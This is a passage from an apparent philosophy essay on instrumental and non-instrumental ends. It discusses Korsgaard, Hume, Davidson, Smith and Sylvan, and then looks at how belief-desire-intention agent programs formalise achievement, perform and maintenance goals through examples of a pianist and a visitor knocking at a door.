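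The argument works against anyone who identifies our ends with our strongest desires, but its last step is weaker. Consider a burglar who despises burglary, decides to rob a house anyway, and leaves his tools at home out of laziness. He has failed by his own standards because he had settled on a plan, even though he never thought the robbery was worth doing. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, observes that we don't seem to be really required to take the means to ends we merely happen to desire, and that this tempts us to bring morality into instrumental reason. The burglar example gives us a reason to resist that temptation. Having an end requires more than a desire, but a firm intention may be enough.

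Korsgaard has since revised part of the argument. She used to say that agents first lay down an end as a law for themselves and then lay down the means. She now thinks that we normally adopt an end only as part of a whole action. Someone who could get to Paris only by stealing the fare, stowing away on a ship or crossing the Atlantic in a canoe can give up on going without breaking any rule. Strictly speaking, she says, there are no separate hypothetical imperatives, because the principle by which we judge a whole action already covers the means.

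The rule about means doesn't require anyone to satisfy as many desires as possible, either. As Korsgaard points out, someone addicted to heroin may want it even though taking it will leave him less satisfied overall. He can apply the rule to getting heroin or to getting the greatest overall satisfaction, but it doesn't determine which he should prefer. A model that maximises total satisfaction therefore depends on an assumption about what his ends should be, and that assumption needs a defence.

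### Dreier's reply

Humeans hold that our reasons depend on our desires. The rule that we should take the means to our ends is awkward for them because it seems to apply to everyone, whatever they desire. If Humeans accept this requirement, Kantians can ask why they won't accept others of the same kind.

James Dreier gave an influential answer in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997). He agrees that the rule about means doesn't get its authority from a desire, but argues that this is because the rule has a special status that others lack. Suppose a student wants to pass an exam and knows she must study to pass, but isn't moved at all to study. Giving her another desire, to take the means to her ends, wouldn't help. Studying would satisfy that desire too, but her problem is that knowing how to satisfy a desire doesn't move her.

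Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in a story about a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Adding a premise that the conclusion follows doesn't help, because the tortoise accepts that too and still won't draw the conclusion. We must already be following some rules in our reasoning before anything else can count as a reason. Dreier thinks the rule about means is one of them.

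An agent seems able to have reasons without accepting the rule against false promises. A man who cares nothing for honesty can still see reasons to eat, to work and to visit his mother. If he came to want to be honest, that desire would give him a reason to keep his word, as desires ordinarily do. This blocks the argument that anyone who accepts one requirement that doesn't depend on desire must accept the rest. It doesn't show that the rule about taking the means to one's ends is the only such requirement, so Kantians can still look for another that an agent can't do without.

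### Does acting commit us to anything?

*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution*, explains how she tries to derive Kant's hypothetical and categorical imperatives from what it is to act. On her view, to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. To be a cause, you have to use means that work, which gives us the hypothetical imperative. But the cause must be you, not just some force within you. Suppose that you have two desires and can't satisfy both. If the stronger one simply determines what you do, you haven't chosen between them. To choose, you have to identify with some principle for deciding between them, and a principle applies to every relevantly similar case. So, on her view, anyone who acts is already trying to follow the categorical imperative.

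The reviewer isn't convinced, and uses an example from Harry Frankfurt to explain why. A mother decides that she has better reasons to give up her child for adoption than to keep him. When the time comes to sign the papers, she can't bring herself to do it, and she sides with her desire to keep him. She need not think that other mothers should do the same, or even that she should do it again with another child. Yet it would be very strange to say that she hasn't acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* uses Korsgaard's comparison between a person and a state to raise a further doubt. Democracies try to direct nearly everything within their borders only in emergencies such as all-out war. Perhaps a person also doesn't need to be the author of everything she does in so demanding a sense.

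If Korsgaard's argument succeeds, it shows that we must act on principles that we would apply to all similar cases. A consistent egoist could do that, so the argument isn't enough to show that we must be moral. What she calls the moral law requires principles that all rational beings could act on together.

David Enoch's objection would apply even if all these gaps could be filled. He argues that the standards of agency bind us only if we have a reason to be agents, and that this reason can't come from those standards. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they give you no reason to play chess. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent except that it has no interest in doing what agency requires and doesn't mind if we refuse to call it an agent.

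Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency, unlike chess, can't be questioned from the outside. Playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up again are all exercises of agency. A chess player can step outside the game to ask whether it is worth playing, but someone who asks whether she has any reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. This is true even of a person considering suicide. If the shmagent is really arguing with us, it is an agent. Otherwise, its words mean no more than they would if a trained parrot recited them.

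Enoch also suggests that someone might take part in agency only under protest. A person can play chess this way, for example by moving the pieces correctly because somebody is pointing a gun at her. But she still moves them intentionally and for a reason, and as Ferrero says, anyone who pretended to be an agent would have to be one.

Ferrero shows that nobody can reject agency from outside as they might reject chess. He concedes that this disarms a certain kind of sceptic without refuting him, and he doesn't try to derive any particular moral rule. Not every philosopher who rejects Enoch's objection relies on inescapability. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. None of this settles whether a man who makes a false promise has violated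 a standard of agency. We need arguments such as Korsgaard's to settle that, and Frankfurt's example remains a serious problem for hers.

A modeller can leave open whether the categorical imperative really binds us, because people can act on a principle even if it doesn't bind them. Suppose a woman refuses to make a false promise because she thinks it would be wrong whatever she wanted. Even if she is mistaken about that, a model on which she refuses to protect her reputation would give the wrong reason for her refusal.

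## Stating the end as the content of a desire

To represent an end in desire psychology, a modeller states it as what the agent desires and adds a belief that connects it with what the agent is doing. This is easy in the case of the man running to catch the 8.15. It is harder in the case of the woman at her friend's door, because the modeller has to decide whether she desires a state of affairs or an action, and whether she believes that knocking will lead to what she desires or that knocking is itself an instance of it.

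### Where the questions stop

The model descends from David Hume. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he can't give a further reason. He might say instead that he needs his health for his work, his work for money and money for pleasure, but he can't give a reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume concludes that something must be desirable "on its own account", since the chain of reasons can't go on for ever.

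Both chains end in pleasure or the avoidance of pain, but Hume doesn't think that all our desires are selfish. In the same appendix he calls virtue an end that we desire without expecting any reward. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, he lists benevolence and kindness to children among our basic instincts, and says that an injured man can want his enemy punished whether or not he gains by it. Hume thinks we may overlook such desires because some are so calm that we know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. The woman may feel nothing like a craving as she raises her hand to knock, but that isn't evidence that she lacks a desire to respect her friend's privacy.

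Hume's account of the connecting belief is much narrower, because it allows only beliefs about causes. He argues that reason can't move us by itself. We use it to learn what causes what, and our desire for a thing then spreads to whatever would produce it. If we find out that an action wouldn't produce the thing, we become indifferent to the action. His account fits the man who exercises, but the woman isn't knocking for the sake of anything her knock will cause.

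### Davidson's formula

Donald Davidson gave the model a more flexible form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). On his account, an agent's reason consists of a favourable attitude, or "pro-attitude", to actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and the two together cause the action. Pro-attitudes range from urges to a sense of duty.

Davidson's formula doesn't mention an outcome. We can pick out a kind of action by its effects, as when we describe flicking a switch as lighting a room, but we can also pick one out as keeping a promise or respecting someone's privacy. The formula therefore doesn't require an agent to act from a desire for some anticipated outcome, although Velleman may be right, in *The Guise of the Good*, that the agent in much philosophy of action acts only from such a desire. The woman can simply favour respecting her friend's privacy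 and believe that knocking and waiting would be a case of it.

This flexible formula is also easy to misuse, because any action belongs to countless kinds. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, repeats Davidson's example of a man who flicks a switch, lights the room and surprises a prowler he didn't know about. He did all of this in one action but didn't surprise the prowler intentionally. Similarly, the woman's knock makes a noise and helps her stay on good terms with her friend. Even if she would welcome the good terms, they aren't her reason unless wanting them caused her to knock. Davidson therefore insists that the attitude and the belief must cause the action, not merely count in favour of it.

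### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) gives the best-known argument that a desire must always be present. The argument relies on direction of fit, which Tolvanen explains with an example from Anscombe. A man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. If the man's list doesn't match his basket, he should change what is in the basket, but if the detective's record doesn't match it, the detective should change the record. A desire is like the shopping list, since the world has to fit it, and a belief is like the detective's record, since it has to fit the world.

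Smith's argument has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. To be in a state that the world has to fit is to desire something.

As Smith (1988) puts it in *Reason and Desire*, discovering that the world doesn't match a belief is a ground for changing the belief, whereas discovering that it doesn't match a goal is a ground for changing the world. A belief therefore can't motivate on its own, so every motivating reason includes a desire.

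The third premise is the most doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that intentions have the same direction of fit as desires. Someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday doesn't give up the intention on noticing that she hasn't been yet. So the premise is false unless intentions count as desires, and if they do, "desire" means little more than "state of aiming at something". Philip Pettit replied in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had neither identified the central issue nor settled it in the Humeans' favour. (Michael Thompson goes further and denies that "I want" names a mental state at all.)

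Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the woman has a desire. It leaves open what the desire is for, which is the modeller's main question. Someone who accepts all three premises can still write the desire either as "that my friend's privacy be respected" or as "to respect my friend's privacy".

Smith's own explanation of direction of fit does favour outcomes, though. He suggests that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when we perceive that it isn't, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and to dispose us to bring it about. *Belief & Desire* (Petersson 2000) defends the belief-desire model but finds this explanation too simple. Some desires fade when their objects are absent. Others persist while we can see that we have what we want, and dispose us to keep it going. The pianist's desire to be playing seems to be of this last type. Halfway through the slow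 movement, the world already fits that desire and she carries on. A modeller who treats desire as a mechanism for detecting and closing gaps between the world and a target will have trouble explaining why she doesn't stop.

### What the woman and the pianist want

If we write the woman's desire as "that my friend's privacy be respected" and her belief as "knocking will bring this about", somebody else's good behaviour would satisfy the desire just as well as her own. As we saw, the desire could also lead her to barge in to stop two other intruders.

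Changing the desire to "that I respect my friend's privacy" prevents this, but leaves a similar problem. Suppose the friend's timetable is pinned up inside the room, and the woman could avoid disturbing her friend for the rest of the term by walking in today and reading it. If she wanted to perform as many respectful acts as possible, it would be rational for her to walk in, because she would be treating her own respectfulness as something to promote. But she wants to respect her friend's privacy in whatever she is doing now, and she won't trade an intrusion today for several courtesies next month.

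The pianist isn't promoting anything either. If she were, she might do better to leave recordings playing in every room. But "respecting" doesn't describe her very well, since she could avoid disrespecting music by leaving the piano shut. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan adds a third response to value, which is to engage with it, for example by making art or taking pleasure in it. We should both respect people, by not violating their rights, and engage with them, by loving them.

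The pianist, then, wants to play this sonata and to play it well. Her enjoyment isn't a further goal, just as it isn't for the woman who dances. Sylvan quotes Robert Audi's remark that to want something for pleasure is to want it for the qualities that make it attractive. If the pianist loves how the slow movement unfolds, that belongs in the description of what she wants to play.

### Two kinds of connecting belief

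A connecting belief can be about either a causal or a constitutive relation between the agent's action and what she wants.

| What the agent desires | Connecting belief | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|
| To catch the 8.15 | Running will get me there in time | Causal |
| To stay healthy | Exercise will keep me healthy | Causal |
| To respect my friend's privacy | Knocking and waiting is what respecting it consists in here | Constitutive |
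| To play the sonata | Playing this measure is part of playing it | Constitutive |

The two kinds of belief can be wrong in different ways. If the man runs and misses his train, he was wrong about what running would achieve. Suppose the woman's friend has asked everyone to send a message before coming upstairs. The woman may correctly predict every effect of her knock and still be wrong about what respecting her friend's privacy involves. To correct her mistake, she needs to learn more about her friend's wishes, or perhaps think harder about privacy.

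Many actions depend on both causal and constitutive beliefs. The woman has the causal belief that rapping on the wood will make a sound her friend can hear, and the constitutive belief that making this sound and waiting for an answer is the respectful thing to do. For the mathematician who wants to do mathematics well, the constitutive belief is the difficult one, because she has to work out what would count as doing it well in this proof.

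Hume's remark about indifference applies to both kinds of belief. If the woman learned that the room was now an empty storeroom, she would no longer care about knocking. So her wish to knock depends on her wish to respect her friend's privacy, even though she isn't using the knock to produce anything.

### Sylvan's argument

Sylvan argues that such cases involve no instrumental reasoning. Sylvan defines instrumental reasoning as intending to bring about some state of affairs, believing that an action would help, and so intending to do the action to bring that state about. For example, someone might decide to pursue disarmament because it would help to bring peace.

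Someone who knocks out of respect reasons differently. She intends to respect her friend's privacy and asks herself what that would involve now. She concludes that it would involve knocking and waiting for permission to enter, so she intends to do that. Sylvan grants that she brings about a state in which her friend's privacy is respected, and that an observer could describe her knock as a "constitutive means" to this state. But that description would misrepresent her reasoning, which was about what respect is on this occasion. Sylvan claims only that people can think about privacy in this way, not that it is the morally correct way to think about it.

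The argument requires that an attitude can depend on another attitude without being instrumental. Sylvan gives the example of a scarf from a friend, which you might treasure even if you rarely wear it and own warmer ones. You value it because it is a token of the friendship, so its value to you is derivative, but you don't expect the scarf to do anything for the friendship. Rudolph's attitude to his wedding ring was similar. Sylvan thinks that intentions can be derivative in the same way.

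An earlier draft of the paper applies this idea to Smith's worry about people who want to do whatever is right. If such a person helps a friend only because helping is right, she seems to make a fetish of rightness and to care too little about the friend. Sylvan replies that her general intention to do what is right, together with her belief that helping is what is right here, can lead her to intend to help for its own sake, since an intention derived from another need not be merely instrumental.

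Sylvan also appeals to a difference between "for the sake of" and "in order to". We can act for the sake of a friend or a value such as honesty, but we can't act "in order to" a friend or honesty. We can also do something for its own sake, but not in order to do that very thing. Yet whenever we act in order to do something, we also act for the sake of doing it. If a man went to the fridge in order to get milk, he went there for the sake of getting milk, however odd that sounds. "For the sake of" is therefore the more general relation, and Sylvan argues that a basic account of practical reasoning should use it, just as basic physics explains a kicked ball's motion by a law about forces in general.

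Sylvan finally draws a much stronger conclusion, that we can do without the idea of instrumental rationality altogether. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying a block is part of building the house, and buying the blocks only puts her in a position to build it. Sylvan says that neither is a means. On this view, treating one's own actions purely as means would be a form of alienation, like that of a factory worker who sees no point in the work apart from the wages.

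### The Humean reply

A Humean can accept nearly everything in the privacy example. The woman desires to respect her friend's privacy, she believes that respecting it consists in knocking, and the two states cause her to knock. This fits Davidson's formula exactly, and it also fits Smith's, which requires only a desire to do one thing and a belief that she would do it if she did another. Sylvan's own pattern of reasoning starts from an intention and a belief, and Sylvan leaves open whether the values behind it are desire-like or belief-like states.

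Hubin (1999) makes this move explicitly in *What's Special About Humeanism*, which defends a Humean theory of reasons for action. He counts climbing Everest as a means to climbing the world's tallest mountain. Climbing Everest fits that description but doesn't cause a separate climb. Hubin admits that this use of "means" is somewhat artificial, but it does no harm as long as the model records which kind of belief the agent has.

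Hubin also allows the content of a desire to include who brought something about, when, how and why. Suppose a man longs for the respect of his estranged brother, and a surgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. If the man refuses, he may have realised that he wanted only respect he had earned, in which case he hasn't failed to take the means to his end. A Humean could similarly say that the woman desires an outcome in which she herself, on this occasion, respects her friend's privacy. That would probably predict her choices correctly, but it describes something for her to bring about, and she was thinking about her friend. "To respect her privacy" is shorter and closer to her own thought.

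Sylvan's argument therefore succeeds against a model in which every desire is for a state of affairs and every connecting belief is causal, but it doesn't refute belief-desire models in general. Hume's own account of the connecting belief is vulnerable to it, as is any model built on the assumption that "goal" means "future state".

The stronger claim, that our actions are never means, is hard to accept. A man with a fever swallows a tablet before he goes to sleep. The fall in his temperature isn't something he does, so swallowing the tablet can't be part of doing it, and the tablet does more than put him in a position to recover. Sylvan might say that the tablet is the means, and that swallowing it is part of how the man looks after himself. But the man still swallows it because of what he thinks it will cause, and he isn't alienated in doing so.

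The point about "for the sake of" is harder for a Humean to accommodate. The content of a desire is something that could happen or that someone could do, and a friend is neither. Two visitors might both want to respect the privacy of whoever is behind the door, one for her friend's sake and the other for the sake of the house rules. To distinguish them, the model needs another attitude, such as caring about the friend, and a belief that respecting her privacy is a fitting way to treat someone one cares about. Hubin uses "desire" to include caring and valuing, so a Humean can add this. But caring about a person is more than being disposed to bring something about, so a model that includes only such dispositions will not represent the friend as the one for whose sake the visitor acts.

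### Nagel on where the desire comes from

Thomas Nagel raised a different doubt in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepted that a desire underlies every intentional action, but pointed out that we arrive at some desires, which he called motivated desires, by deliberating. Often another desire explains them, as the man's desire to catch his train explains his desire to run. Nagel argued that sometimes there is no other desire. Perhaps the woman came to want to knock simply because she recognised that this was her friend's room and that her friend gets to decide who enters it. Her desire would then be real, but it would result from her seeing a reason and would not be the source of her motivation.

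Smith answers that beliefs can't motivate desires, because a motive must contain a goal and a belief doesn't. He compares this with ordinary inference. If you believe that the shop shuts at noon on Sundays and that today is Sunday, you will come to believe that it shuts at noon today. Your earlier beliefs explain the new one, but they aren't your motives for holding it. We call a belief motivated only when somebody holds it because they want to, as in wishful thinking. In the same way, Smith says, a belief might rationally explain a desire without motivating it.

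This answer gives Nagel most of what he wanted. Smith says he hasn't refuted the view that reason can give rise to desires, only corrected how its defenders describe it. A stricter Humean has to deny that reasoning can produce a desire without starting from one. Neil Sinhababu takes this position in *Humean Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, arguing that the effects of desire on our thinking explain the supposed counterexamples better than rival theories do. On such a view, the woman must already have cared about her friend, or about not intruding on people, and that concern motivated her once she learned whose room it was. This would explain why another visitor might learn the same fact and still walk in.

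Nagel's defenders can reply that the same thing happens with evidence. Two people can hear the same argument and only one be persuaded, yet we don't conclude that the other lacked a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers think we need basic dispositions to respond to reasons to explain how reflection changes our beliefs. These philosophers ask why the same dispositions couldn't also explain how reflection changes our intentions. A Humean could call such a disposition a desire, but that would win the argument only by broadening the meaning of the word again.

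The two accounts would be easier to tell apart if the woman quarrelled with her friend and stopped caring about her. She should then lose interest in knocking if her desire came from affection for her friend, but knock as before if she was responding to the fact that it was someone else's room. If she still knocked, a Humean could attribute this to a general concern for other people's privacy. Whichever account is right, a modeller can record her belief about whose room it is as the ground of her desire, so that the model doesn't represent a considered response to her friend as a brute urge to knock.

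## Stating the end as a goal in a belief-desire-intention program

Writing the pianist's end into a BDI agent raises questions that didn't arise when we wrote it as a desire. A programmer has to specify what starts the action, what counts as having done it, and what happens afterwards, while a philosopher can simply say that a desire and a belief together cause it.

### Bratman on intentions

The intention component of BDI agents comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who published *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* in 1987. Bratman argued that intentions, especially those about the future, have a role of their own, whereas most philosophical accounts of rational agency treated them as reducible to beliefs and desires.

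Suppose the pianist decides at breakfast to play the sonata at six. She also wanted to see a film, and wanting to play didn't settle which she would do, but her decision does. It gives her new problems to solve, such as when to eat, and rules out conflicting plans, such as going to the early showing. Bratman thinks we need intentions because we have limited time to think and can't reconsider everything whenever something changes. She might still change her mind if a neighbour fell ill, but she won't reconsider her plans from the beginning every hour.

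In *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), van Zee, Doder and colleagues describe a household robot that lacks this stability. Its owner sends it out for beer. On the way, the owner's partner tells it to go home and clean, and as it is about to start mopping, a friend asks it to clear the snow off a car. The robot takes up each new task and finishes none of them.

An intention settles what someone will do, but not what she will do it for. An upcoming exam could make the pianist just as committed to practising scales she hates. So adding intentions to a model doesn't by itself add non-instrumental ends. It does help with Korsgaard's example of the man who avoids the dentist, because a program that stores a commitment to saving the tooth separately from its desires can fail to act on that commitment.

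### From intentions to logic

The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque turned Bratman's ideas into a formal logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They analysed an intention as a goal that an agent persists with unless it comes to believe that it has achieved the goal, that it can't achieve it, or that its reason for having it no longer applies.

Rao and Georgeff, in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), instead treat intentions as separate from beliefs and goals. They represent an agent's possible futures as trees whose branches are the courses of action open to it. In their example, a politician called Phil believes that he can stand for the House of Representatives again, stand for the Senate, or retire. His belief trees include all three options. His goal trees leave out retirement, which he doesn't take seriously, and his intention trees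 keep only the branches he judges best.

Their logic can express that an event has just happened, so it can represent a goal of doing something as well as a goal of getting something. Their account of how intentions form is more traditional. An agent that already intends an end lists the possible means, chooses the best one and commits to it.

Rao and Georgeff also distinguished several degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded one if it no longer has the goal. All of them stop once they believe they have succeeded, which makes sense for deliveries but is less obviously right for music.

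### One cycle of the program

Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, in *Goals in Agent Systems* (2008), describe what happens to a goal from the moment a BDI agent adopts it. For the delivery robot, one cycle might go as follows:

1. *It updates its beliefs.* These are stored sentences, such as "the parcel is in the post room". The robot's sensors report that the lift isn't working, so it deletes the sentence saying that it is.
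2. *It adopts a goal.* Someone asks for the parcel in room 4. The robot stores the goal as suspended, and activates it when it is free to pursue it.
3. *It finds a plan.* It searches a library of recipes, each labelled with the goal it serves and the circumstances it suits. Because the lift isn't working, it chooses the recipe that uses the ramp.
4. *It executes the plan.* It takes one step at a time and checks its beliefs between steps. If it can't carry out a step, it can discard the plan and look for another.
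5. *It drops the goal.* It does this when it believes that the parcel is in room 4, or that it can't get the parcel there.

The main advantage of this design is that it separates the goal from the plan. If the robot reaches room 4 and finds that the parcel fell off on the way, it still has its goal and can make a new plan. This is useful when a plan matters only for its result.

### The types of goal

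Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, which describes a history as a sequence of states. ◇ ("eventually") means "now or at some later time", and □ ("always") means "now and at every later time". In the formulas below, φ stands for any statement about the world, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and B means "the agent believes that".

| Type of goal | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
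| Achieve | ◇φ | Eventually the parcel is in room 4 |
| Maintain | □φ | The battery is always above 10 per cent |
| Perform | ◇done(a) | Eventually the robot has carried out the action of sweeping the corridor |
| Query | ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) | Eventually the robot has a belief about whether room 4 is locked |

Programmers sometimes call perform goals "goals-to-do" and the others "goals-to-be". This is close to the distinction between ends that are actions and ends that are states of affairs, so a BDI programmer doesn't have to start by asking which state the pianist wants. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define goals broadly, as representing the histories, or ways events could unfold, that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. In principle, any set of histories could be a goal. A critic who says that a BDI agent can only aim at future states is therefore mistaken, at least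 about what a programmer can write down.

### Performing as a kind of achieving

The difficulty begins when van Riemsdijk and colleagues turn these formulas into something a computer can run. They represent each goal as a set of rules for activating, suspending or dropping it when the program has a certain belief. The program checks some rules while carrying out a plan, and others only when it has no plan in progress, either because it hasn't found one yet or because it has just finished one.

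An achievement goal has a success condition *s* and a failure condition *f*. In the ordinary version, A(*s*, *f*), the program drops the goal as soon as it believes that either condition holds. If the robot learns halfway along the corridor that a colleague has already delivered the parcel, it stops. In a second version, A′(*s*, *f*), the program checks the two conditions only when it has no plan in progress, so the robot completes its trip first.

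A perform goal has no obvious success condition of this kind, because the point is to do something, whatever state the world is in afterwards. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues solve this by having the program record its own progress. Once it has carried out a plan for goal *g* from beginning to end without errors, it adds the sentence "succeeded(*g*)" to its beliefs. It then drops the goal. There is no failure condition, so *f* is simply "false", a condition that never holds. The rules for a perform goal P are now exactly the rules for the second kind of achievement goal:

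P ≡ A′(succeeded(*g*), false)

A goal of doing something amounts to a goal of reaching a state in which a plan for doing it has run to completion.

An Aristotelian may object that this turns all doing into making, with "succeeded" as the product. But it is an unusual product, because the program adds "succeeded(*g*)" only after it has itself carried out a plan for *g*, whereas a colleague could put the parcel in room 4 for it. Moving a finished temple onto the site would satisfy a builder's achievement goal, but moving a pianist straight to the last bar wouldn't satisfy her perform goal. Completing the plan also isn't a further effect of running it. So the reduction is mostly a way of recording what the program has done, and does less harm than it first seems to.

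The treatment of plans is more of a problem. Every plan comes from a single function for means-end reasoning, which takes a goal and the agent's beliefs and returns a plan. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues say that a plan is a means of fulfilling a goal, whether the goal is to reach a state or to do something. Suppose the pianist's plan is to walk to the piano, open the lid, and play the first, second and third movements. Walking to the piano only puts her in a position to play, while playing the slow movement is part of what she wants to do. If the lid is already open, she can skip opening it and lose nothing, but she can't skip the slow movement to save time. The program stores all of these as steps in a plan and doesn't represent the difference, even though the programmer knows it. The framework would allow each step to be labelled as causal or constitutive, which would be a fairly easy improvement.

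A perform goal can also succeed when the action is done badly. "Succeeded" means that the plan ran without errors, so the pianist succeeds even if she plays every note in a bored and wooden way. For Aristotle, the end of action is to act well. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues observe that a perform goal is usually only a name that the program uses to look up a recipe. If the library contains two recipes called "play the sonata", one of them at double speed, the goal doesn't determine which one the program should use. The programmer can delete the bad recipe, but then the standard of good playing exists only in the programmer's head. Adding a test for good playing to the success condition would be better, but no one knows how to write such a test.

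### The sonata as three different goals

Suppose the pianist's phone rings halfway through the slow movement. She answers it, talks for ten minutes and hangs up. What a BDI agent in her place would do next depends on which type of goal it has.

If the program has an *achievement* goal, the programmer must choose a state for it to achieve. If the state is that the sonata's last bar has sounded, the program could achieve it by playing only the last bar. It also wouldn't return to the piano if someone put on a recording during the phone call and let it run to the end. Changing the state to "I have played the sonata" excludes the recording. But the pianist has played this sonata many times, and the program drops an achievement goal immediately if its success condition already holds, so it would never start playing. "I have played the sonata through this evening" works better, but it effectively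 turns the achievement goal into a perform goal.

With a *perform* goal, the program can suspend both the goal and its plan during the call. Afterwards it continues from the next bar. A human pianist might well go back to the start of the movement, since she wants to hear it whole, and a programmer could write a recipe that did so. After the last bar, the program records its success and drops the goal. This is roughly how the pianist behaves. (If she had adopted the goal twice because she wanted to play the sonata twice, one performance would cancel both, unless the programmer gave each its own label.)

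But the pianist may sit down again tomorrow because she still loves the sonata, and once the program has dropped its goal, nothing in it corresponds to her love. To explain why she returns, we would need to know what leads her to adopt the goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues deliberately leave that out and assume that the program starts with a stock of goals it may adopt.

A *maintenance* goal fits the pianist's desire better in one respect, because her desire to be playing doesn't go away while she is playing. The goal would be □φ, where φ is "I am playing the sonata". To keep φ true, a program would have to foresee threats to it and sometimes refrain from acting, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues say that their simple rules can't easily represent this. Their framework can run a reactive version, □(¬φ → ◇φ), which means that whenever φ is false, it eventually becomes true again. The phone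 call makes φ false, so the program makes a plan to resume. The end of the sonata also makes φ false, so the program makes a new plan and starts the sonata again. It will repeat this indefinitely, because it never drops a reactive maintenance goal.

The programmer can prevent this by telling the program to keep playing only until the sonata is over. The behaviour is then about right, but the explanation is still wrong. A reactive maintenance goal prompts action when a condition has lapsed, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, whereas the pianist isn't playing to end a silence.

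The perform goal therefore comes closest to the pianist's end. It matches her choices this evening well, and it doesn't give her a false purpose such as hearing the last bar. But a program that played the sonata to annoy the neighbours could have the same perform goal as one step in a larger plan. The pianist's goal differs because it doesn't serve a further one, and a modeller would have to look at the rest of the program to see that.

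### Richer goals and the closed door

Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (2011), extended the framework to goals with more complicated patterns in time. One of their examples is a personal assistant program that has to arrange a meeting and then keep everyone available until it takes place. Another is an assistant that must not book travel until someone has approved the budget:

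¬bookTravel U budgetApproved

The symbol U means "until". An earlier paper, *A unified interaction-aware goal framework* by Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk, describes this type of goal as refraining from something until a condition holds. Dastani and colleagues translate each of their new patterns into achievement and maintenance goals, and prove that a program that handles those correctly will also satisfy the more complicated formulas. They still write the perform goal as ◇done(a). They add a much better way of saying when a condition should hold, but this doesn't help much with the pianist example.

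It is more useful for the woman at her friend's door. We can adapt one of their patterns to say that whenever she is at a closed door, she doesn't enter until someone invites her in:

□(atClosedDoor → (¬enter U invited))

This avoids two problems we met when we wrote her end as a desire. She has no reason to look for doors to knock on, because the formula only applies when she is at one. She also can't make up for an intrusion today with several courtesies next month, because a single intrusion makes the formula false.

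However, the formula is too strong, because in this logic "φ until ψ" is true only if ψ eventually happens. If nobody answers and the woman leaves quietly, the formula is false even though she has behaved well. A program with this goal might even knock for an hour to get an invitation, just as the assistant might have plans for getting the budget approved. We can fix this with a weaker "until" that is also true if she never enters.

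Even the corrected formula gives her nothing to do. Dastani and colleagues expect a programmer to combine the rule about travel with a separate goal of booking travel, and the rule about doors likewise needs a separate goal, such as asking her friend a question. The formula therefore constrains how she pursues her other goals but doesn't add a new kind of end. This is less of a failure than it sounds, since Kant says we should think of humanity as something we must never act against. But the formula is the same whether a visitor waits for a friend's sake, as she does, or because he is afraid of being shouted at.

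### Learned desires and a vocabulary for goals

Most work on BDI agents since then has been about other parts of the model. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI agents or similar programs. Of these, 81 deal with planning, representing beliefs, or both. Only a few represent desires, mostly as text or as lists of numbers inside a neural network. Option generation, the step in which an agent works out what it might pursue given its beliefs and current intentions, would have to explain why the pianist goes back to the piano tomorrow, but none of the papers deals with it.

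Agiollo and Omicini define desires as the states of the world that an agent aims to achieve. Machine learning has changed how these programs store desires, but it hasn't yet added a new kind of end. A desire stored as text could include the words "for its own sake", but they would make a difference only if the program planned differently because of them, for example by not replacing the slow movement with something quicker.

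*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard vocabulary for describing agents in different programs. Under its rules, every intention fulfils some desire, every plan addresses some goal, and every action brings about some state of the world. It defines goals as descriptions of desirable future states, not as a kind of desire, so that several agents can share a goal. In the main example, a student called Mark has the goal of a degree in computer science, and his plan includes enrolling, passing exams and attending the graduation ceremony.

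Zuppiroli and colleagues connect this account of goals with Aristotle through telicity, which concerns whether an event has an inherent or intended endpoint. The sonata has an endpoint, but the pianist doesn't play in order to reach it. To describe her in this vocabulary, we have to invent a future state for her plan to achieve, such as the sonata's having been played. The vocabulary is designed for goals like Mark's degree, so it makes her motivation look more like his than it is.

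More promisingly, the vocabulary lets a programmer attach a justification to any belief, desire or intention. We could use this to record the different reasons the two people had for returning wallets. But this only adds a record of the agent's reason, not a new kind of end or a constraint, and the program may plan in the same way whatever reason is recorded.

### Separating moral reasons from the choice of means

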